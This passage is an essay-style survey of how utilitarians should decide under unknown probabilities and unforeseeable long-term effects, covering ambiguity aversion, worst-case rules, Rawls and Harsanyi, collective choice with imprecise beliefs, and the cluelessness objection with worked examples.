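Defenders of a single probability add that the difference between known and unknown chances is a matter of perception. A chance seems unknown when people feel that information is missing, and that feeling can come and go while the situation stays the same. For example, an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls seems to offer a known chance of drawing red. If someone points out that the ball will come from the top layer, and that nobody knows how many red balls are in that layer, the chance seems unknown.

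*Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* uses an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, where people choose the winning colour themselves. Since they could pick either colour, the average of their two chances of winning is 50 percent whatever the urn contains. People who learn this become less averse to the unknown urn, but not entirely neutral.

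The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made a similar point in reply to Ellsberg. In the laboratory example, suppose the minister could also order a drug that works only on yellow. If she tosses a coin to choose between the drugs for black and yellow, her chance of getting one that works is half of b/90 plus half of (60 − b)/90, where b is now the number of black vials. That is 1/3 for every value of b, the same chance as the drug for red. The toss removes the ambiguity she disliked, but once the coin lands she holds a drug whose chance of working is unknown, and her aversion to ambiguity will make her want to exchange it for the drug for red.

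Doubt about the right probability also leaves the expected total unchanged. If the minister thinks every value between 0.85 and 0.97 equally likely, B saves 910 people on average, the same number as if she were certain of 0.91. Her doubt matters only if she can reduce it before she decides, for example by running another trial.

Such estimates can be tested against results. Weather forecasters get constant feedback, and it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they give a 70 percent chance of rain. If the experts behind a figure like 0.91 have a similar record, a government that always chooses the safe programme in such cases will save, on average, ten fewer people each time.

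### The case for a range

In the hard cases, there is no record on which to base probabilities. Bradley (2022) notes in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* that it seems unreasonable to demand precise probabilities from people whose evidence would leave the choice of any one arbitrary.

Even the midpoint of a range can be arbitrary, because it can depend on how the range is expressed. B's chance of failing lies between 3 and 15 percent. The midpoint is 9 percent, which makes B's chance of working 0.91. The same range can be expressed as between 1 failure in 33 and 1 in 7. The midpoint is then about 1 in 20, which makes the chance of working 0.95. If programme A saved 930 people instead of 900, the minister's choice would depend on how the experts had phrased their report.

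A single number also does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim she knows nothing about. A range of probabilities can represent the difference between these states of mind. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows in how she should respond to new evidence. Ten heads in a row should hardly change her view of the coin, while ten pieces of evidence for the claim should change her view of it a great deal.

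Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, defends caution about unknown probabilities in decisions about pandemics and climate change, where policymakers lack a reasoned basis for assigning probabilities. But the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as its middle. Under the worst-case rule, the minister's choice depends on the range's lower end, 0.85. Had the experts put it at 0.91, the minister would have chosen B. It is hard to see why evidence that doesn't justify an exact probability should justify an exact limit.

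### Refusing a free test

The most serious objection to worst-case reasoning concerns what happens when people get new information. Suppose the minister in the laboratory example has ordered the drug for black and yellow, which saves 600 people on average. A free, instant test can now show whether the strain is yellow. If it is, both drugs in choice 2 save everyone, so the result makes no difference.

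If it isn't, the strain is red or black. The drug for red and yellow would then save 300 people on average if there are 60 black vials, and all 900 if there are none. The drug the minister ordered would save 600 on average if there are 60 black vials, and nobody if there are none. She now prefers the drug for red and yellow because its worst case is better, 300 saved against 0. So the test either leads her to switch or shows that the two drugs would work equally well.

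She can foresee this before the test. Taking the test amounts to choosing the drug for red and yellow, which she values at 300 lives because there might be no yellow vials. She values keeping her original order at 600. So she should refuse the test, and she would rather have a programme that saves 301 people for certain than take the test and then choose. A minister who has a single probability for each strain never has a reason to refuse free information, because at worst she can ignore it.

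Berger and Bosetti report that economists disagree about this. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that aversion to ambiguity is irrational because it leads to such behaviour. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues reply that people who violate Savage's conditions may be able to calculate with probabilities, and are only admitting that the theory requires more information than they have.

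That reply explains why someone would start with a range, but not why she should turn down the test. She could decide to stick to her original drug whatever the test shows, as resolute choosers do, but she would then act against her own judgment when the time came to choose. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider suggested restricting the ranges that people may use, so that plans and later judgments agree. In the laboratory example, the chance of the red strain would have to range from 1/9 to 1, even though the minister has counted 30 red vials out of 90.

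The permissive rule doesn't require anyone to refuse information, but it allows people to move step by step into a worse position. A minister who has ordered programme A may cancel it for B, since neither is better at every probability. For the same reason, she may then cancel B for a delayed version of A that saves 890 people, when she could have saved 900 by keeping A. She can avoid this by taking into account what she has turned down, but then two ministers with the same options and the same evidence may have to choose differently because they turned down different options earlier.

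These problems seem worse than having to pick a somewhat arbitrary number, at least for decisions about other people's lives. A utilitarian also has no independent reason to focus on the worst case, because none of the theory's four moral claims gives extra weight to bad possibilities. But these arguments don't show that 0.91 is the right number. When A and B are this close, more evidence may help the minister more than any rule, if there is time to gather it.

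### Not knowing who you will be

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how people should choose moral principles without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi's impartial observer assumes an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance, who know neither their own place nor the particular circumstances of their society, have no basis for assigning probabilities. He argued that they would use maximin and would therefore accept only inequalities that benefit the worst off.

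Rawls thought maximin suitable when probability estimates are very unreliable, when people care little for anything above the minimum they can guarantee, and when the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. He did not recommend it for everyday choices. In 1975 Harsanyi attacked the rule with the example of someone in New York who has a tedious, badly paid job and is offered a good one in Chicago. He would have to fly to take it, and because the plane might crash, under maximin he would stay in New York.

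Suppose two possible societies each have 100 people. In one, 99 people have 100 units of well-being and one person has 9. In the other, everybody has 10. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would have an expected well-being of 99.09 units in the unequal society and 10 in the equal one. Maximin ranks the equal society higher because its worst-off member has 10 units rather than 9.

Unknown probabilities alone give little support to the maximin answer. Suppose the person choosing considers a range of probabilities that she will be the one unlucky member, and judges each society by its lowest expected value across that range. If the range runs up to 50 percent, the unequal society is still worth at least 54.5 units. She will prefer the equal society only if her range includes a probability of more than 98.9 percent that she will be that one person in a hundred.

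Harsanyi also had a better defence of equal chances than an appeal to ignorance. He allowed readers to take them as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight. On that reading, the chance of being a particular person is a moral weight rather than an estimate, and a 99 percent chance of being the worst-off person would give that person's well-being more weight than everyone else's combined. The dispute between equal chances and maximin is therefore mainly about universality and summing. Rawls could still say that nobody behind the veil knows how many people in their society are rich or poor, and that this is a real case of unknown probabilities.

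The two problems have much the same mathematics. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that the members of a population play the role of possible states of the world in decision theory, so aversion to inequality corresponds to aversion to risk. A planner might judge a society by the person a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Rawls's rule is the limiting case, where the planner looks at the lowest person. In the example, the person a tenth of the way up has 100 units in the unequal society, so only a planner who looks at the bottom 1 percent will prefer the equal one. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) uses the same correspondence for inequality of opportunity. A person's social type replaces the unknown state, and the incomes open to people of that type replace a lottery.

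### Extending Harsanyi's theorem

Bradley asks what happens to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem when the probabilities are unknown. Bradley's conditions are much weaker than Harsanyi's, and all the main theories of choice under risk and ambiguity satisfy the ones about rationality. The overall ranking must be complete and consistent, and it must not depend on who has which level of well-being. If one prospect has at least as good an outcome as another in every state of the world, it must be at least as good overall. Bradley also weakens ex ante Pareto to leave room for concern about equality.

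The conditions imply the sure-thing principle and rule out any aversion to ambiguity, both in the overall ranking and in judgments of what is good for each person. Anyone who wants to keep that aversion has to give up at least one of the conditions.

A small example shows how the conflict arises under full ex ante Pareto. Suppose again that a doctor has medicine for only one of Ann and Ben. She could toss a fair coin, or she could draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and yellow balls and save Ann if it is black and Ben if it is yellow. With either method, one person lives and one dies in every possible state, so by universality the two methods are equally good in every state and therefore equally good overall. But if an unknown chance is worse for a person than a known chance of 50 percent, the coin is better for both Ann and Ben. By ex ante Pareto, the coin is then better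 overall, which is a contradiction.

Classical utilitarians can avoid this problem by denying that an unknown chance is in itself worse for anybody. They have a good reason to deny it, because they are hedonists who think only feelings make a life better or worse, and a chance that nobody worries about isn't a feeling. If they allowed people to be averse to ambiguity, they would have to choose between the total and ex ante Pareto, and could no longer criticize egalitarians for violating ex ante Pareto.

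Rowe and Voorhoeve accept ambiguity aversion and combine it with a concern for equality. According to *moral burden of ambiguity aversion* (2020), they hold that we should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in prospects and in how people's lives turn out.

### Whose probabilities should a planner use?

A range of probabilities often comes from disagreement. Economists have recently studied whether the conflict Mongin found between ex ante Pareto and expected utility goes away if the people who disagree admit they are unsure.

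*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) summarizes and extends a 2016 paper in which Eric Danan and colleagues examined people who follow the permissive rule. They assumed that for each person there are two outcomes that differ only for that person. If the planner must agree whenever everyone judges one option at least as good as another, she has to add up people's utilities with some set of weights, and her range of probabilities must lie within the range of every person whose weight is above zero. Suppose Ann thinks B's chance is between 0.85 and 0.93 and Ben thinks it is between 0.89 and 0.97. The planner can respect both of them with any range inside 0.89 to 0.93. If their ranges didn't overlap, she would have to give one of them zero weight.

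Nakamura lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. One option is at least as good as another if, at every probability, it falls short of the other by no more than the penalty. This seems a more realistic account of doubt than a range with sharp ends, but it makes agreement harder. The planner can respect everyone only if there is a probability that all of them consider most plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure is 0.91 and Ben's is 0.92, the planner must ignore one of them, even if they agree about almost everything else.

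Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask how a planner should choose for people who withhold judgment. If nobody regards one option as at least as good as another, should the planner also not regard it that way? They prove that a planner who follows this principle must ignore all but one person's interests, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities. The only exception is when everyone shares one exact probability.

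Their example shows why. A reform will raise Ann's well-being by 30 units and lower Bob's by 70 in one state of the world, and will do the reverse in the other. Both think the chance of the state that favours Ann is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 Ann expects to gain 10 units, and at 0.2 Bob does. So neither can say that keeping the old policy is at least as good as the reform, and by the principle the planner can't either. But the reform lowers total well-being by 40 units in both states. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different probability from the same range.

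A utilitarian should reject the principle in this case, since the loss of 40 units is certain. As noted earlier, disagreement about facts is a reason to apply ex ante Pareto only when everyone's prospects depend on the same probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura's example shows that sharing a range of probabilities isn't enough.

They also prove a more hopeful result for choices in which people agree about which outcomes are better. The planner again adds up people's utilities. Whichever probability we pick from each person's range, the planner's own range must contain some weighted average of the ones we picked. Suppose the reform gives Ann and Bob 30 units each in one state and takes 70 from each in the other, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the good state is at least 0.7. Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, so neither can endorse the reform. A planner who settled on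 0.8 would impose it on them. The condition rules this out, because her range must include at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A range containing only 0.5 would satisfy it.

In the vaccine example, however, the condition conflicts with using a single probability. If everyone thinks B's chance is between 0.85 and 0.97, the planner's range must include all those values. A minister who settles on 0.91 and orders B makes a judgment that no citizen was willing to make. She can fairly answer that citizens may suspend judgment, but she has to order something. Kurata and Nakamura themselves suggest treating the choice of a range and the final decision as separate steps, and making the decision by a rule such as the worst case or a mixture.

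People can be unsure about their own interests as well as about facts. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who know the probabilities but not exactly how much they value each outcome, so each person has several possible utility functions. If the planner respects their shared reluctance to judge, then for every combination of one function from each person, she must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination.

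In all these results, the planner adds up utilities. As with Harsanyi's theorem, equal weights require universality, and the utilities may not measure pleasure. But disagreement and doubt about the probabilities give a utilitarian no new reason to stop summing utilities.

### Equal chances and unknown totals

Sometimes we know each person's chance of dying but not how many people will die together. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city protecting its buildings against an earthquake. With three buildings, it can make two completely safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each a 2/3 chance of standing.

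Under the first plan, exactly one building collapses. Under the second, one collapses on average, but the actual number depends on how the ground moves. It might be that exactly one always falls, or that all three fall together with a chance of 1/3 and otherwise none does. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when the total of people's chances of survival is fixed, making those chances more equal always widens the set of possible distributions of deaths, and that no other change widens it while keeping everything that was possible before.

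Planners who care about equal chances therefore have to accept more ambiguity about the total number of deaths. Some planners judge options by a weighted mix of the worst and best cases. Such a planner always favours more equal chances only if she puts all the weight on the best case or likes taking risks with the number of deaths. She always avoids the extra ambiguity only if she puts all the weight on the worst case or is risk-averse about the number of deaths. She can do both only if she is indifferent between all ways of dividing the same total.

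A utilitarian who goes by the expected number of lives is indifferent in this way. That number depends only on each person's chance, so both plans have an expected loss of one building, however the collapses are linked. She needs to know whether the buildings will fall together only if losing all three would do more than three times the harm of losing one.

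## Acting when distant effects cannot be foreseen

Programme A is certain to save 900 people, but nobody will ever find out everything that follows from it. Many of those people will have children who would not otherwise have existed, and their descendants will go on affecting the world for as long as there are people in it. Utilitarians give later people's well-being the same weight as our own. We don't know programme B's exact chance of success either, though we will find out whether the vaccine works.

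In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialists have almost no idea how to act, because they cannot foresee the distant effects of their actions. In one of his examples, set a hundred years before Jesus was born in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie. On a whim, he lets her live. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If we judge Richard's act by all its consequences, perhaps he should have killed her.

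Angie is less unusual than she seems in being an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that Hitler has about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent from her generation. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so most of Angie's contemporaries who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably his ancestors too.

Trivial acts also change who is born. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person is then born, and that person in turn affects who else is born.

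Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be.
2. If consequentialism is true, those effects largely determine which act is right.
3. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea which acts are right.
4. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide us.
5. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) give a sharper version of this argument. The Holocaust changed which people were born later, on an enormous scale, so if actual consequences alone make acts right or wrong, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since we clearly can tell, the argument goes, consequentialism must be false.

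### Do distant effects fade or cancel?

Smart thought that we can usually ignore remote consequences because they shrink "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Moore had suggested something similar, more hesitantly. Lenman rejects the idea because changes in who is born multiply. If an act causes one person to be born instead of another, that person will have children and grandchildren who would not otherwise have existed, and so will strangers whose days they happen to disturb.

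Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that an act's good and bad distant effects are unlikely to cancel out fully. Suppose an act has 100 independent distant effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of well-being. The total will typically be about 8 units away from zero. With 10,000 effects it will be about 80 units away, and with a million about 800. Most of the effects cancel, but the remainder grows with the square root of their number, and it will almost certainly be larger than the benefit of helping one old lady across a road.

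Shiller gives a different defence of the idea that an act's effects fade like ripples. If some events are a matter of genuine chance, history may work like shuffling a deck of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle doesn't change anyone's chance of drawing it afterwards. Killing Angie would have prevented Hitler's birth, but it might have barely changed the chance that someone just like him would be born.

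This may be right about history, but it only partly helps a utilitarian. Shiller would not call an act's effects massive if it shifted the chance of a future genocide by 10⁻²⁰. But if 10²³ lives depended on the event, that shift would be worth 1,000 lives in expectation, more than the whole of programme A. A utilitarian can therefore ignore an act's distant effects only if they fade almost completely.

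### When the unknown effects are evenly balanced

A utilitarian who goes by expected value can accept that we never know which act will turn out best. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, could choose sensibly without knowing this. Greaves applies the same reasoning to distant effects. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so together they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and refusing.

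Suppose programme A will eventually make the future either a billion units better or a billion units worse, each with probability 0.5. Its expected value is then 900 + 500 million − 500 million, which is still 900.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule gives contradictory probabilities if we apply it without restriction. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of a red book is 1/2, but if they are red and nine other colours, it is 1/10.

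Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle of indifference. If you know nothing about a coin except that somebody is about to toss it, any probability other than 1/2 for heads seems arbitrary. Medical researchers make similar assumptions when they estimate from a trial how likely a drug is to help. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. So if Lenman's objection works, it also undermines the reasoning of anyone who buys insurance or chooses a career.

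Lenman also thinks that if the invisible effects are so vast, the visible reason for saving a life must be extremely weak, a mere "drop in the ocean". Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, replies that saving a life is worth just as much in absolute terms, even if the act also has far larger effects that we cannot see.

Both replies work only if the unknown effects balance almost exactly. In the example above, if the chance of the better future is 0.499999 instead of 0.5, the expected value of programme A falls from 900 to −1,100. We might assume perfect balance when somebody helps a stranger across a road, but it is much harder to assume when a government saves 900 people.

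### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls the balanced cases simple cluelessness and contrasts them with complex cluelessness. In a complex case, we have some reason to think one act will tend to have better distant effects and some reason to think the other will, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that nets prevent, but saving a child also affects the size of the population. The child may grow up and have children, though parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reports that many studies find such a fall in births, while others find that it offsets only part of the population increase. A larger population may put more strain on resources and wildlife, but it will also contain more people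 who could invent things. Money from abroad may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

We can't treat the effects of a larger population like the story about the dictator, because the opposing evidence isn't symmetrical. On one side is evidence that larger populations produce more inventions, and on the other is evidence about forests and water. Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires us to give a claim a probability of 1/2 just because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive.

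Unforeseeable effects are a bigger problem when the stakes are high. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Donating to a malaria charity presumably changes that risk very slightly, through its effects on population, technology or the environment, but nobody knows whether it raises or lowers the risk.

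Greaves's distinction may not do much to answer the cluelessness objection. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that perfectly balanced evidence may be unusual. Greaves herself raises a different doubt, pointing out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people manage such choices without feeling paralysed.

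### Is almost everything permitted?

Mogensen represents our uncertainty with a range of probabilities and applies Bewley's permissive rule. He compares malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. One wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the nets save the life of a child under five for about $4,500.

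Singer thinks this settles the matter, since saving a life is better than granting a wish. Mogensen replies that saving a life is better only if all else is equal. The difference in expected value comes mainly from distant effects, and if our range of probabilities about them is wide enough, granting the wish will have the higher expected value on at least one probability in that range. Someone who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for comparisons with other leading health charities.

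Mogensen admits he can't prove that the range of probabilities must be so wide, and appeals to the intuition that our evidence is very poor. Chappell thinks the conclusion counts against the premises, because the same reasoning may give us as much reason to support a "For Malaria Foundation" that spreads the disease as a charity that prevents it. This is a strong reply for anyone who is more confident that malaria is bad than that our probabilities must be vague. But it doesn't identify which part of Mogensen's argument is mistaken.

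A stricter rule would permit an act only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. Greaves points out that this rule would forbid both donations, even though the donor has to do something. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which donation is permitted. That describes the donor's discomfort well but doesn't help the donor choose.

### Setting aside what we cannot judge

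Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) work through a simplified version of this choice in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. The donor's money can protect one child from malaria, which is worth 10 units, or grant another child's wish, which is worth 1. Either way, future generations get 50 units if resources last and −100 if resources run out.

| Gift | First child | Second child | Future if resources last | Future if resources run out | Chance that resources run out | Expected total |
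|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | 50 | −100 | 0.3 to 0.8 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 50 | −100 | 0.3 | 6 |

If the nets leave the chance at 0.3, their total is 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 15. If they raise it to 0.8, the total is 10 + 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −60. The nets are better only if the chance stays below 0.36, so neither gift is better across the whole range.

The worst-case rule, the rule of least regret and the middle probability all favour the wish here, partly because in this example the nets can only raise the danger. If the range were 0.1 to 0.5, the middle probability and least regret would favour the nets, but the worst-case rule would still favour the wish.

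Kollin and colleagues want to capture the common-sense view that the donor should choose the nets. They propose to set aside, or "bracket", the future generations, because we can't tell which gift is better for them. Counting only the two children, the nets are better by 10 units to 1.

There are two general ways to do this. In the bottom-up version, we go through the beneficiaries one at a time, drop everyone for whom neither option is clearly at least as good, and add up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, and follow the result if it is the same for all of them. We choose the nets under both versions.

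They come apart when two people's uncertain interests offset each other. Suppose we have no idea how likely it is to rain, and a policy has these effects:

| Option | Weather | Ann | Ben | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Rain | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Old policy | Dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| New policy | Rain | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| New policy | Dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The new policy gives 9 more units in total whatever the weather. But we can't tell which policy is better for Ben or for Carol, because that depends on the rain. The bottom-up version leaves them both out and favors the old policy, which gives Ann one more unit. The top-down version includes everyone, because the comparison is clear for all three people together, and it favors the new policy. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version.

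It still gives odd results when people divide up the work. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gains 1 unit from the old policy whatever the weather, and one official looks after Ann and Ben while another looks after Carol and Dan. Each official will set aside one person and keep the old policy. An official responsible for all four would adopt the new one, which is better by 20 units to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because they think Ben's and Carol's interests add up to a strong reason only when considered together.

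The verdict also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Because our acts change who will exist, Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to count regions of space and time than persons. Suppose one large region contains both the child at risk of malaria and the future generations. We can't tell which gift is better for that region, so we set it aside, including the effect on the child, and the wish comes out ahead by 1 unit to 0. Kollin and colleagues avoid this case by requiring a sufficiently fine division, but it is not obvious how fine the division must be. A similar choice about the colours of books caused trouble for the principle of indifference.

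### Ranking options in a circle

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle. Suppose again that we know nothing about the chance of rain:

| Option | Ann, rain or dry | Ben, rain | Ben, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When we compare X and Y, we can't tell which is better for Ben or for the pair, so we set Ben aside and prefer X, which is better for Ann. We set Ben aside again when we compare Y and Z, and prefer Y because it is better for Ann. But Ben does better with Z than with X whatever the weather, and he gains more than Ann loses. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

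Someone with such a ranking seems easy to exploit. Suppose she holds X and can swap it now for a slightly worse version of X. If she refuses, she will be offered Y for X, and if she refuses that, Z for X. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take Z at the last step, so she would take Y at the step before, because she prefers Y to Z. She is therefore choosing now between the worse version of X and Y. She prefers even the worse version of X to Y, so she accepts it, although she could have kept X by refusing every swap.

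Kollin and colleagues reply that she should first discard any plan that is clearly worse in total expected value, and only then set people aside. Whatever the chance of rain, Z is better in total than X or its worse version, and she can reach Z. She should therefore neither take the worse version now nor keep X to the end. The remaining plans lead to Y or Z. She then sets Ben aside and chooses Y for Ann's sake, so she never accepts the worse version of X when she could have kept X.

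The drawback is that she turns down the worse version of X to get Y, although she would rank that version above Y in a direct comparison. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they give total value priority wherever it is clear. They are less sure about cases in which someone could gather information that would change whom to set aside, and they suspect their rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering it.

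They present bracketing as a ranking of choices, so they need not say that X is a better outcome than Y. That makes the circle less strange, but it departs from classical utilitarianism. A donor who sets future generations aside agrees that their well-being matters as much as anyone's but does not count it when choosing.

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people now over trying to improve the far future, because attempts to make the future safer can backfire. Research meant to prevent pandemics, for instance, may help someone make a biological weapon. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of vagueness in our probabilities undermines the case for putting the far future first. Bracketing doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is about how much we know. If we can tell that some project makes extinction less likely,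 and that survival would be good, we still have to count its effects on the far future, and these will usually outweigh its other effects.

### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

The fourth step of Lenman's argument is that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us, which Chappell denies. Suppose you have to pull a magic lever to the left or to the right, and you know only that the fate of the world depends on which you choose. Morality can't guide you, but it would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. On this view, cluelessness is a sad fact about our situation but not evidence against utilitarianism.

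The reply defends the truth of the theory but leaves it less useful. A legislator can do little with Bentham's test for laws if nobody can tell which laws pass it. Other theories share part of the problem, since almost every moral view gives some weight to consequences. But someone who believes in a duty not to kill has at least one consideration that doesn't depend on distant effects.

In 1971 R. Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of right, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. The classical utilitarians already relied on something like this distinction. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his full account of pleasures and pains before every judgment. Mill answered the complaint that there is no time to calculate by saying that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn that murder and theft damage happiness.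 They can rely on rules against such acts as sailors rely on an almanac that somebody else has calculated.

Mill's rules save time and protect people from bias in their own favour, but it is less clear that they help with effects nobody can foresee. Lenman's objection also applies to choosing a method, because a consequentialist who recommends a rule has to believe that following it will have better consequences than following another. Experience supports that belief for effects people have been able to observe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feedback on very long-term effects is much harder to get. It borrows a comparison from Nozick, in which neolithic people trying to anticipate their influence on the twenty-first century could not even have asked the right questions.

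### Judging rules instead of acts

Rule utilitarians give rules a larger role than Mill's almanac analogy does. They hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being, even when breaking a rule on some occasion would do more good. Act utilitarians treat rules only as guides to the best act.

Smart objects to keeping a rule when breaking it would have better consequences. Cluelessness weakens this objection, because if we can't foresee the total effects of an act, we seldom know when breaking the rule would be better. But cluelessness doesn't show that keeping the rule is better.

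*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) makes a more positive case for rules. It uses statistical theory to argue that we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we should adopt strategies based on those patterns.

Suppose each helpful act does 1 unit of foreseeable good and also has distant effects that are equally likely to add or remove 1,000 units. A single act is about as likely to make things worse as better. But if people follow a rule of helping a million times, the foreseeable good totals a million units, while the total of the distant effects, if they are independent, has a standard deviation of a million units. The rule then has about an 84 percent chance of doing good overall, which rises to about 98 percent after four million acts.

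This answers Lenman's worry about Richard and Angie quite well. A practice of sparing captives can be good even though one captive had a terrible descendant. But this answer works only because the distant effects in the calculation favour neither side. Suppose instead that each life saved tends to make the future worse by 2 units, for example through population growth. The harm from a single rescue would be hard to detect among the random effects, but a million rescues would have about an 84 percent chance of leaving the world worse off, and four million about 98 percent. Repetition averages out random error but does not remove a consistent bias, such as a hidden flaw in programme B's vaccine.

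A rule about malaria nets therefore depends on the same disputed facts about population as a single donation. Rules make simple cluelessness less troubling, but complex cluelessness then affects the choice of rule instead of the choice of act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that rule utilitarians may still be somewhat better placed, because the effects of millions of people adopting a rule can be easier to predict than the effects of one person's act. Demographers, for example, can study how birth rates change when child mortality falls across a whole country, but not what one particular child's grandchildren would have done.
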